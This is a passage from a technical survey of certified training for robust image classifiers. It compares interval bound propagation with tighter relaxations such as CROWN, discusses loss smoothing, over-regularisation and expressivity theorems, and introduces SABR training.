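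The clearest evidence that the search for weights fails comes from hBox, a small refinement of IBP. hBox keeps exact formulas through weighted sums and stable ReLUs, and uses IBP's range for unstable ones. On any network, it certifies every picture that IBP certifies, so the MNIST network that reached 86.8% with IBP must reach at least 86.8% with hBox. Yet when Jovanović and colleagues trained with hBox, they got only 83.7%, which means gradient descent missed weights that would have given a better result.

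This argument does not apply to CROWN, because CROWN is not tighter than IBP on every network. Its lower line $z$ can fall below zero, which a ReLU's output never does. For the input range [−0.2, 0.6], the line gives a lower bound of −0.2, while IBP gives 0. This weakness can be severe on networks trained with IBP. On one such MNIST network at $\epsilon = 0.3$, Zhang and colleagues failed to certify 10.68% of the images with IBP and 65.26% with CROWN.

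### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues propose that two properties matter besides tightness. The first is continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights should cause only a small change in the bound.

A network with one weight shows how hBox breaks this rule. The input $x$ ranges over [−1, 1], two hidden units both compute $\text{ReLU}(x + w)$, and the output is their difference, which is always 0. While $w$ lies between −1 and 1, both units are unstable, and hBox gives each the range $[0, 1 + w]$ without recording that they are equal, so its lower bound on the output is $-(1 + w)$. When $w$ reaches 1, both units become stable, their formulas cancel, and the bound jumps from −2 to 0.

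Suppose we start training at $w = 0.9$ to raise the bound. Following the gradient decreases $w$ to $-1$, where both units are off for every input. Increasing $w$ by 0.1 instead would have made the bound exact with both units still working, but the gradient gives no indication of this. IBP gives the same bound up to $w = 1$ and then stays at −2, so it is looser beyond that point but never jumps.

CROWN's lower bound jumps when the method switches between its two lower lines. For the output $\text{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, the bound is 1 at $w = 0$ and drops to almost 0 as soon as $w$ is positive. Wong and Kolter's bounds have no such jumps. As $l$ approaches 0, $\lambda$ approaches 1, and their upper and lower lines merge smoothly into the formula for a ReLU that is always on.

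### Sensitivity to the weights

The second property, sensitivity, measures how complicated the bound becomes as the weights move. Jovanović and colleagues shift the weights of the first layer by a distance $\delta$ along the gradient and write the bound as a function of $\delta$. For IBP, this function consists of straight pieces. For Wong and Kolter's bounds, the slope $\lambda$ is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on $\delta$, and each further layer multiplies and adds such ratios, so the bound becomes one polynomial divided by another. With two hidden layers of $M$ neurons, the degree of these polynomials can reach $6M^2$ in the worst case, or 60,000 for $M = 100$. Functions of high degree can have many local minima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

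The five relaxations combine these properties in different ways. The table gives each one's certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same relaxation used for training and certification.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Jumps | Sensitivity | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, dense | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | No | Low | 86.8% | 74.0% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | Yes | Low | 83.7% | 57.0% | 20.0% |
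| CROWN-IBP, $\beta = 1$ | 2.15 | Yes | High | 75.4% | 70.5% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | No | High | 69.8% | 64.2% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | Yes | High | 70.2% | 57.3% | Out of memory |

Only IBP has neither defect, and it has the best result in every column. The ranking stayed largely the same when the initial weights, the learning rate, the optimiser and the amount of training data were changed. But the two defects do not predict how the other four relaxations rank. CROWN-IBP has both and still does better than hBox and Wong and Kolter's bounds in two of the three columns.

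A more controlled experiment loosened IBP in two ways. Before every ReLU, one version widened both ends of the range by a fixed amount $\omega$. The other widened them by an amount that varied in a sawtooth between 0 and $\omega$, which made the bound tighter but gave it jumps. With $\omega = 1$ on the convolutional MNIST network, the fixed version averaged 80.0% certified accuracy over four runs. The sawtooth version averaged 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with a thousand times as many. So jumps alone can greatly reduce certified accuracy, although the benefit of a tighter bound can outweigh the harm from a few jumps.

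Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but none of the repaired versions beat IBP. Fixing one property usually made another worse. For instance, CROWN loses its jumps if it uses the lower line $z$ even for ReLUs that are always off, but the bound then becomes very loose.

The paradox mostly disappears at small radii. On the dense MNIST network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, Wong and Kolter's bounds gave 98.3% clean and 92.5% certified accuracy, compared with 94.8% and 89.5% for IBP. A smaller box leaves fewer ReLUs unstable, so jumps and sensitivity probably do less harm.

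### Measuring the loss during training

In 2021, Lee, Lee and colleagues reached a similar explanation in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* by following training step by step. They trained CIFAR-10 networks while raising $\epsilon$ to 8/255. At the start, the loss was 0.85 with Wong and Kolter's bounds, 1.20 with CROWN-IBP at $\beta = 1$, and 1.64 with IBP. By the end, IBP had the lowest test error, at 73.19%, compared with 73.91% for Wong and Kolter's bounds and 75.82% for CROWN-IBP.

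They also measured how much the loss varied along the gradient and how much the gradient changed between steps. IBP's loss varied little throughout. The gradients were less stable for Wong and Kolter's bounds early in the ramp-up and for CROWN-IBP midway through.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the slopes of the linear bounds. A linear relaxation bounds each output by a formula $g \cdot x' + b$ over all allowed inputs $x'$. IBP uses constant bounds, so $g$ is zero. Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the gradient of the loss can change in one step. Two of the limit's three terms depend on how $g$ varies with the weights, and both are zero for IBP. A higher limit does not prove that the gradient changes more, so the argument relies heavily on the measurements. The theorem also assumes a smoothness that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP lack because, as Jovanović and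 colleagues point out, they are discontinuous.

Lee and colleagues then tested the idea with a new relaxation, which varied the lines in CROWN-IBP by setting many of their slopes to zero. The new method started at the same loss as CROWN-IBP, 1.20, and reached a test error of 70.92%, lower than any of the other three methods. This is good evidence that a tight bound can beat IBP even at 8/255 if its loss is smooth enough.

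### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the tight relaxations and changed the optimisation. They replace the loss at the weights $\theta$ with its average over slightly different weights, drawn from a normal distribution:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\, \sigma^2 I)}\bigl[L(\theta')\bigr].$$

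The noise affects only the weights and only during training, so certificates for the finished network are still deterministic.

Balauca and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, averaging the loss turns a jump into a slope and makes local minima shallower. In a small network, noise with $\sigma = 10^{-6}$ left a bad minimum of the CROWN loss in place, $5 \cdot 10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5 \cdot 10^{-4}$ made the loss almost flat.

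Nobody can compute the average exactly, so they estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE, a method borrowed from reinforcement learning, draws random changes $d_i$ to the weights and compares the loss on either side:

$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta) \ \propto\ \sum_i d_i\,\bigl[L(\theta + d_i) - L(\theta - d_i)\bigr].$$

It uses only values of the loss, so a jump between the two points affects the result. But 256 evaluations explore only 128 directions, while even a tiny network has thousands of weights. Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) instead averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly altered copies of the network. It is up to 40 times faster, but neither ordinary gradients nor their average contain information about nearby jumps. Gains from RGS are therefore weaker evidence that jumps caused the problem.

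Balauca and colleagues first trained a network with 5,200 weights on MNIST and one with 6,800 on CIFAR-10. They certified all networks with the same complete verifier, which removes the advantage of testing each network with its own training bound. The certified accuracies were:

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
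| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP beats CROWN in every row with ordinary gradients, and PGPE reverses that order in every row, as the optimisation account predicts. At the two larger radii, however, IBP with ordinary gradients remains the best of the four combinations. The comparison is imperfect because only the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks. In a separate MNIST test, the starting network already had 94.02% certified accuracy, and the PGPE run that used the most compute raised this only to 94.50%.

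### Larger networks and the price of tight bounds

RGS made it possible to train CNN5, a five-layer network with 281,000 weights on CIFAR-10. The table includes MTL-IBP, a strong later method that combines an adversarial loss with the IBP loss.

| Training of CNN5 | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% | 41.05% | 29.12% |
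| CROWN, ordinary gradient | 65.43% | 53.16% | – | – |
| CROWN, RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% | 40.10% | 25.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% | 44.53% | 29.62% |

On this deeper network at 2/255, CROWN without smoothing has almost eight percentage points higher certified accuracy than IBP, and RGS adds less than two more, so most of the gain comes from tightness. Balauca and colleagues expected tightness to matter more in deeper networks, because the errors of a loose bound can grow exponentially from layer to layer. On a wider version with 1.25 million weights, CROWN with RGS reached 72.64% clean and 59.34% certified accuracy, compared with 70.60% and 56.36% for MTL-IBP.

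At 8/255, CROWN still performed poorly with smoothing. Starting from weights trained with IBP raised its result to 29.25%, barely above IBP alone. Balauca and colleagues speculate that a large box makes many more ReLUs unstable, so the network needs stronger regularisation than CROWN provides for a verifier to succeed. If so, IBP's loose bounds would themselves help at large radii, and its smooth loss would be only part of its advantage. Lee and colleagues got a better result at 8/255, which is some evidence against this explanation, though they compared their method with weaker IBP networks than those of Shi and colleagues.

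The practical obstacle to training with tight bounds is still computation time. IBP trains CNN5 on CIFAR-10 in one hour on one GPU. CROWN with RGS needs 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 for all 160 epochs. RGS only doubles CROWN's training time, so most of the time goes into computing the bounds. Balauca and colleagues did not have enough compute to train CNN7 this way. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP reaches 63.24% certified accuracy, more than any of their smaller networks.

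PGPE doesn't need the gradient of the bound, so it can also train with relaxations that ordinary training cannot use, such as α-CROWN, which adjusts the lower linear bounds separately for each input. On an MNIST network with only 1,100 weights, α-CROWN with PGPE reached 85.15% certified accuracy, compared with 85.00% for CROWN with PGPE and 82.46% for ordinary IBP. The α-CROWN run took about 880 GPU-hours.

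Multi-neuron relaxations are tighter still, because they bound several ReLUs jointly. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) reduces the computation they need by applying them only to a few neurons, chosen with the rules that verifiers use to decide where to branch. The method verifies networks after training. PGPE could in principle train on such bounds, but only for small networks. In 2026, De Palma still described IBP as the method of choice for training in general, while noting that tighter relaxations can produce networks able to represent more functions.

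## What is over-regularisation, and is it built into interval bounds?

Training on interval bounds makes a network robust, as intended, but it also pushes the network towards weights whose interval bounds are tight. A network can be robust without such weights. This extra constraint is called over-regularisation, and it reduces accuracy.

### The centre and the radius of a margin

Interval bound propagation gives every margin a range. If the range for the margin over class $i$ has centre $c_i$ and radius $r_i$, the guaranteed minimum is

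$$\underline{m}_i = c_i - r_i .$$

When every ReLU stays on or stays off throughout the box, the centre is simply the clean margin $m_i$, which decides whether the network classifies the unaltered picture correctly. The radius is the largest drop from the clean margin that IBP cannot rule out. (An unstable ReLU also moves the centre, because it cuts off the negative part of its range.) The IBP loss is then

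$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{r_i}\, e^{-m_i}\Bigr),$$

which is the ordinary loss with each wrong class counted $e^{r_i}$ times. IBP training therefore minimises the clean loss plus a penalty that grows with the radii.

Each radius is a sum of two parts,

$$r_i = r_i^* + s_i ,$$

where $r_i^*$ is the largest drop that an allowed perturbation can really cause and $s_i$ is the excess due to loose bounds. In the earlier two-input example, both parts are 0.4. The penalty adds 0.360 to the clean loss, and more than half of that, 0.200, comes from the excess.

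The excess matters because it depends on the weights, so gradient descent tries to reduce it. With two classes, the derivative of the IBP loss with respect to a weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{IBP}}}{\partial w} = q\,\Bigl(\frac{\partial r^*}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial s}{\partial w} - \frac{\partial m}{\partial w}\Bigr), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\underline{m}}} .$$

Training on the worst-case loss would involve only $r^*$ and $m$. The term in $s$ penalises any weight that loosens the bounds, even one that makes the network more robust. Over-regularisation is the effect of $s$ on the trained network.

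### A useful weight that IBP training shrinks

A third class turns the two-input example into a case where this does damage. As before, $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, and $x_1$ enters both hidden units with the weight $w$:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(w x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(w x_1 - x_2).$$

The correct class has score $h_1 + h_2$, the second class has score $2h_2$, and the new third class has a constant score of 1. When both ReLUs are active, the margin over the second class is $2x_2$ and the margin over the third is $2w x_1 - 1$. A larger $w$ therefore increases the margin over the third class without changing the margin over the second.

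The IBP bounds on the two margins are $0.2 - 0.4w$ and $1.6w - 1.4$, while the true minima are $0.2$ and $1.6w - 1$. The losses are:

| $w$ | Worst-case loss | IBP loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.862 | 1.112 |
| 1.5 | 0.725 | 1.051 |
| 2 | 0.657 | 1.094 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 1.322 |

The worst-case loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, but the IBP loss is lowest near $w = 1.5$. If IBP training starts at $w = 3$, it halves the weight and raises the worst-case loss. IBP still cannot certify the result, because it certifies against the second class only when $w$ is below 0.5 and against the third only when $w$ is above 0.875. The network is in fact robust at this input for every $w$ above 0.625.

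### Propagation tightness

To measure how loose the bounds of a whole network are, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, divide the radius of the smallest box that contains every possible output by the radius of the box that IBP computes:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{radius of the best output box}}{\text{radius of the IBP box}} .$$

They call this ratio propagation tightness. It is 1 if IBP is exact and close to 0 if the bounds are nearly useless. In the original two-input example, the margin $2x_2$ can move by $2\epsilon$ and the IBP bound is $4\epsilon$, so the tightness is 0.5. With the weight $w$, it is $1/(1+w)$, so a smaller $w$ gives tighter bounds.

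Tightness differs from the width of the ranges, which earlier researchers tried to control. Doubling all the weights in the last layer makes the output ranges twice as wide but doesn't change the tightness.

Finding the best box for a ReLU network is as hard as verifying the network. But for a small enough perturbation, no ReLU switches on or off, and the network behaves like a linear one made up of the active units. Mao and colleagues computed the tightness of this linear network at each image and compared it with exact values from a solver on a three-layer MNIST network. The average error was at most 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05, the radius used in training, and 2.2% at 0.1.

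### When interval bounds are exact

Linear networks also show what a network has to give up to make IBP exact. Take two layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and no ReLUs. The whole network multiplies its input by $W_2 W_1$, so the best output box has radius $|W_2 W_1|\,\epsilon$. IBP handles the layers one at a time and gets $|W_2||W_1|\,\epsilon$. The two agree for every box only if

$$\Bigl|\sum_k (W_2)_{ik} (W_1)_{kj}\Bigr| \ =\ \sum_k \bigl|(W_2)_{ik} (W_1)_{kj}\bigr| \qquad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

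Each product in these sums belongs to one path, from input $j$ through hidden unit $k$ to output $i$. The two sides are equal exactly when no two paths between the same input and output have opposite signs. The bound in the two-input example is loose because the two paths from $x_1$ to the margin have opposite signs and cancel.

A network can avoid cancellation by having no negative weights, but this is not the only way. What the condition really restricts is the pattern of signs in $W_2 W_1$. Consider two inputs, two outputs and hidden units that all have nonzero weights to the four of them. There are four input–output pairs. For any single hidden unit, the product of its four path weights is a square,

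$$\bigl((W_2)_{ik}\,(W_2)_{i'k}\,(W_1)_{kj}\,(W_1)_{kj'}\bigr)^2 > 0 .$$

Without cancellation, each entry of $W_2W_1$ has the same sign as its paths, so the product of the four entries must be positive too. Any three of their signs therefore determine the fourth. For a matrix of 10 outputs and 10 inputs, this means only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

The condition excludes a network that computes both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, because that requires three positive entries and one negative one. More generally, it must be possible to reverse the signs of some inputs so that each output either rises with every input or falls with every input. A classifier that meets the condition could not use one pixel as evidence against both cats and dogs and another as evidence against cats but for dogs. Deeper networks have more paths between each input and output, so the condition is stricter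 for them.

A network can avoid cancellation by setting some weights to zero. If one hidden unit copies $x_1$ and another copies $x_2$, there is only one path from each input to each output, and IBP is exact for both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. Gowal and colleagues observed that the first-layer filters of IBP-trained networks are very sparse, which fits this explanation. But a network that avoids cancellation this way needs more units, because a unit that serves only one purpose is less useful than one that several outputs share.

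### Width and depth before training

A freshly initialised network has nearly random signs, so its paths cancel heavily. For two linear layers with random normal weights and $n$ hidden units, Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio of the average radii is

$$\tau(n) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\bigl(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\bigr)}{n\;\Gamma\bigl(\tfrac{n}{2}\bigr)} \ \approx\ \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}} ,$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. With 500 hidden units, the tightness is 0.056. Each further pair of layers multiplies in another such factor, so seven layers with 500 units each have a tightness of at most about 0.0002. ReLUs raise the two-layer figure by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, because they switch off half of the paths.

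None of these values depends on the size of the weights. Shi and colleagues' initialisation keeps the ranges from growing with depth, but the bounds remain just as loose relative to the best box.

### How training changes tightness

IBP training should raise tightness, since reducing the excess is an easy way to lower the loss. Mao and colleagues prove this for linear networks under strong conditions. All inputs and outputs must have the same tightness, and changing the weights must alter the IBP radii proportionally much more than it alters the best possible radii. A small gradient step on the radius penalty then never lowers the tightness. They have since verified their proofs with Lean, a program that checks mathematics. Because the conditions are so restrictive, the experiments are stronger evidence than the proofs.

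Those experiments used a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with values of $\epsilon$ from 0.00001 to 0.05. Tightness rose with $\epsilon$ to 0.98 under IBP but hardly changed under PGD. Clean accuracy fell sharply as tightness rose. The high tightness also lowered certified accuracy up to $\epsilon = 0.005$ (about 1.3/255), but from $\epsilon = 0.01$ (about 2.6/255) it helped the verifier enough to raise certified accuracy.

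A second experiment compared five training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT uses no interval bounds, IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty, and SABR propagates a box smaller than the perturbation set.

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Tightness | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
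| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At each radius, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences between them and the other methods mean little. But at 2/255, IBP-R has 15 percentage points more clean accuracy than IBP and almost 11 points more certified accuracy, with bounds about 24 times looser. At 8/255, SABR certifies as many images as IBP and has six points more clean accuracy.

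These comparisons are the most direct evidence of over-regularisation. The same architecture can be more accurate and at least as certifiable, so IBP must have constrained it more than certification required. The comparisons also show that how tight the bounds should be depends on the radius. At 2/255 a modern verifier can certify networks with very loose interval bounds, whereas at 8/255 the two methods with the highest certified accuracy both have a tightness of at least 0.95.

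### Why wider networks help

After training, a network needs width for another reason. Images contain many more pixel values than independent features, so a narrow layer can often compress an image without losing information. Mao and colleagues study the simplest case, in which points with $d$ coordinates vary in only $k$ random directions. A linear layer with $k$ units can encode these points, and the next layer can reconstruct them perfectly.

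When $d$ is very large, this compression makes the best box around the reconstructed output wider than the input box by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{k}$, and the IBP box wider by a factor of about $2k/\pi$. For $k = 100$, these factors are about 8 and 64. Only a layer as wide as the input avoids this widening, because it can copy every coordinate separately.

Experiments with IBP training are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues varied the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times the usual size. Each increase in width let IBP certify a larger share of the training images, though the gains shrank, and tightness slowly fell. Among networks with 3 to 13 layers, the one with seven fitted the training data best. In deeper networks tightness rose again and accuracy dropped, which suggests that limiting the growth of the bounds through so many layers used up the added capacity.

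The gains from increasing the width are mostly small on test images. The table gives certified accuracy at the usual width and the larger one, measured with a complete verifier.

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Larger width | IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 4× | 98.10% → 98.23% | 98.20% → 98.32% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 4× | 93.26% → 93.35% | 93.38% → 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2× | 55.85% → 56.18% | 62.84% → 63.28% |
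| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2× | 34.17% → 33.98% | 34.12% → 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 2× | 19.46% → 19.92% | 21.21% → 21.36% |

Mao and colleagues write that width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but IBP at 8/255 is an exception. Some other gains are tiny, such as nine more certified test images for IBP on MNIST at 0.3. The largest gain for a convolutional network was 1.2 points, for IBP-R at 2/255. Narrow networks benefit far more from added width. In a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy at 0.1 from 67.71% to 79.89% and clean accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31%. Insufficient width therefore accounts for part of the accuracy lost with IBP, but it explains little of the loss that remains at the size of CNN7.

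### The cost that adversarial training also pays

Only part of the lost accuracy is due to over-regularisation. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, even though it computes no bounds and leaves tightness close to zero. In the four-layer network, PGD training's clean accuracy fell from 81.2% at 2/255 to 69.3% at 8/255, a loss of about 12 points that tighter bounds could not recover.

The earlier CNN7 results from CTBENCH can be used to roughly separate the clean accuracy lost to PGD training from the further loss under IBP. At 2/255, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points compared with ordinary training, and IBP lowers it by another 21.2. At 8/255, the two drops are 12.6 and 30.2 points, so the loss from PGD training is almost five times as large as at 2/255.

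The second step is an upper estimate of over-regularisation, because some of the extra constraint may be needed for any verifier to succeed in reasonable time. But the extra constraint does not make the networks more resistant to attack.

### Networks that IBP can certify exist

The comparison of training methods shows that IBP training loses more accuracy than it needs to on these networks, but it does not settle whether a network with tight interval bounds has to be inaccurate. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that such a network can be accurate. For any continuous function $f$ on a closed, bounded region and any error $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network whose IBP lower and upper bounds on every box in the region are within $\delta$ of the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on that box.

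This is possible because the same function has many different networks, and their bounds can differ greatly. Take the function that equals 1 up to $x = 0$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $x = 1$ and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{ReLU}\bigl(1 - \text{ReLU}(x)\bigr).$$

On the box [0, 2], IBP gives the first network the range [−1, 2] and the second the exact range [0, 1]. In the second network, the inner ReLU removes everything on one side of the slope and the outer ReLU removes everything on the other, so the range contains only values the network can output.

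The proof also relies on clipping ranges. Baader and colleagues divide $f$ into horizontal slices of height $\delta/2$ and approximate each slice with a separate network built from small bumps on a grid. They clip every slice so its bounds are off by at most its height. On any box, at most two slices at each end of the range are imprecise, which limits the error in each bound to $\delta$.

The theorem implies that if an image classifier is robust on some set of pictures, and a complete verifier can prove it, then another network exists that classifies those pictures just as well and that IBP alone can certify on all of them. This follows from choosing $\delta$ smaller than the smallest true worst-case margin over the set. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find such a network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

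The required network may be far too large to build, though. A grid with only two cells along each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture has about $10^{924}$ cells. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most other activation functions and shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no general construction can be efficient. With a fast method of turning any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, one could quickly find the range of the original network's outputs by converting it and running IBP once. The paper proves that estimating this range is harder than any NP-complete problem if the error has to be below half of the possible range. So even someone who already has a robust network has no efficient general way to convert it into one that IBP can certify. This result concerns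 the worst case, and the networks that people want to train may be easier to convert.

### Three points that no network can handle completely

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove a seemingly opposite result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Their dataset has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network should output a negative number at the outer points and a positive number at 0. Neighbouring points are two apart, so a perfect classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. There is no ReLU network, of any size or shape, for which IBP can prove robustness at all of those radii.

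The proof uses the fact that if a network has the same output at two different inputs, the IBP range of some box strictly between them contains that output. A classifier that is robust at all radii below 1 has to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so its output is 0 at both −1 and 1. Some box strictly between these points therefore has 0 in its IBP range. A box around 0 with a radius slightly below 1 contains this smaller box, so its IBP range also includes 0, and IBP cannot prove robustness at 0 for that radius.

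A simple family of networks shows how this fits with the existence theorem. For a number $t$ from 0 up to but not including 1, let

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{ReLU}(x - t) + \text{ReLU}(-x - t)}{1 - t} .$$

With $t = 0$ this is $1 - |x|$, which classifies all three points robustly at every radius below 1. But on the box $[-r, r]$, IBP allows both ReLUs to equal $r$ at once and gets a minimum of $1 - 2r$, so it can certify the middle point only for radii below 0.5. For general $t$ this limit is $(1 + t)/2$ and the slope is $1/(1 - t)$. At $t = 0.9$ they are 0.95 and 10, and as $t$ approaches 1, the limit approaches 1 while the slope grows without bound. So the impossibility theorem rules out exact bounds at every radius, but the existence theorem still guarantees bounds as close to exact as one wants.

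For networks with a single hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a limit that holds even at smaller radii. They place points at even numbers with alternating labels and require an output of exactly +1 or −1 at each. For a radius $\alpha$ of at most 1, no such network can be certified with IBP on $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points, which is nine points for $\alpha = 0.5$. Each time the function changes direction, it needs another ReLU, and there is no later layer to cut off that ReLU's contribution further along the line. The contributions cancel in the network, but IBP adds up their sizes, so the total becomes too large at one end of the row. Deeper networks avoid this problem because their later layers can clip the ranges.

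The theorems of Mirman and colleagues do not establish why certified accuracy is lower than ordinary accuracy on real data, although the paper presents them as an explanation. The three-point result matters only when the radius comes arbitrarily close to half the distance between differently labelled points, while a benchmark fixes $\epsilon$ in advance. If images of different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, the existence theorem guarantees a network that IBP can certify on all of them. It does not guarantee that this network classifies new images well, fits on any computer, or can be found by gradient descent. Both theorems are about which networks exist, but the accuracies in the tables also depend on width, data and optimisation.

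### Tighter relaxations have limits too

Other relaxations can be inexact too. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which piecewise linear functions have a network with exact bounds under each of the common relaxations. One of these, the triangle relaxation, bounds an unstable ReLU above by one line and below by both of the lines that CROWN chooses between. It is the tightest possible relaxation that treats each ReLU separately.

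| Relaxation | One input, rising or falling throughout | One input, convex | One input, any | Several inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | All | Not all | Not all | Not all |
| CROWN with a fixed lower line | All | All | Open | Not all |
| Triangle | All | All | Open | Not all |
| Multi-neuron | All | All | All | Not studied |

For functions of one input, tighter relaxations are clearly better. IBP cannot give exact bounds for $|x|$, while all of the other relaxations can. The relaxations also differ in how many networks they bound exactly. A convex function with ten bends can be encoded by 1,024 simple one-layer networks, since each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for all of them, but CROWN with zero as the fixed lower line does so for only one. Baader and colleagues therefore suggest that training with tighter relaxations could find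 better networks if the optimisation problems were solved. The later success of CROWN on five-layer networks at 2/255 supports this suggestion.

With two inputs, even the larger of two numbers is too difficult. A network can compute it as

$$\max(x, y) = y + \text{ReLU}(x - y) .$$

The function $\max(x, y)$ can be written as $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, its true maximum is 1. IBP adds the largest value of each term and gets 2. The triangle relaxation replaces the ReLU by its upper line, $(x - y + 1)/2$, which gives an upper bound of $(x + y + 1)/2$, with a maximum of 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function is exact under the triangle relaxation. This is surprising because the function rises with both inputs, so checking two corners of the box gives its exact range. By the existence theorem, IBP can still come within any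 $\delta$ of the true range if the network is large enough. But exact bounds for functions of several inputs require a method that handles more than one ReLU at a time, such as a multi-neuron relaxation or branch-and-bound, and Baader and colleagues suggest that training may need such methods too.

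## How does training on a smaller perturbation set reduce over-regularisation?

The excess in an interval bound depends on both the weights and the size of the box. A smaller box puts less pressure on the network to tighten its bounds, but it leaves out most of the perturbations that training is supposed to cover. Müller and colleagues deal with this in their method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), by placing a small box around a point that an attack has found.

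### From an attack point to a small box

The subselection ratio $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the radius of the small box to $\lambda\epsilon$. (It has nothing to do with the slope $\lambda$ in Wong and Kolter's relaxation.) For each training picture $x$, SABR takes four steps:

1. Run PGD in the full perturbation set to find a point $x_{\text{adv}}$ with a high loss.
2. Move every pixel value of $x_{\text{adv}}$ that lies more than $(1-\lambda)\epsilon$ from its original value back to that distance. The result is the centre $x'$.
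3. Propagate the box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around $x'$ through the network with IBP.
4. Compute the cross-entropy from the guaranteed minimum margins and use it to update the weights.

In symbols,

$$x' = \Pi_{B_{(1-\lambda)\epsilon}(x)}(x_{\text{adv}}), \qquad L_{\text{SABR}} = L_{\text{IBP}}\ \text{on the box}\ B_{\lambda\epsilon}(x').$$

The second step keeps the box inside the perturbation set, because no value in it can differ from the original by more than $(1-\lambda)\epsilon + \lambda\epsilon = \epsilon$. The attack point stays inside the box, since the projection moves each value by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda = 1$, the only possible centre is $x$, and SABR becomes IBP training. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the box shrinks to the attack point, and SABR becomes adversarial training.

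The attack uses eight steps. The first four have size $0.5\epsilon$, and the step size falls by a factor of ten after the fourth step and again after the seventh. Most other settings, including the initial weights and the penalties during ramp-up, come from Shi and colleagues. Training CNN7 on CIFAR-10 takes about seven hours on one graphics card.

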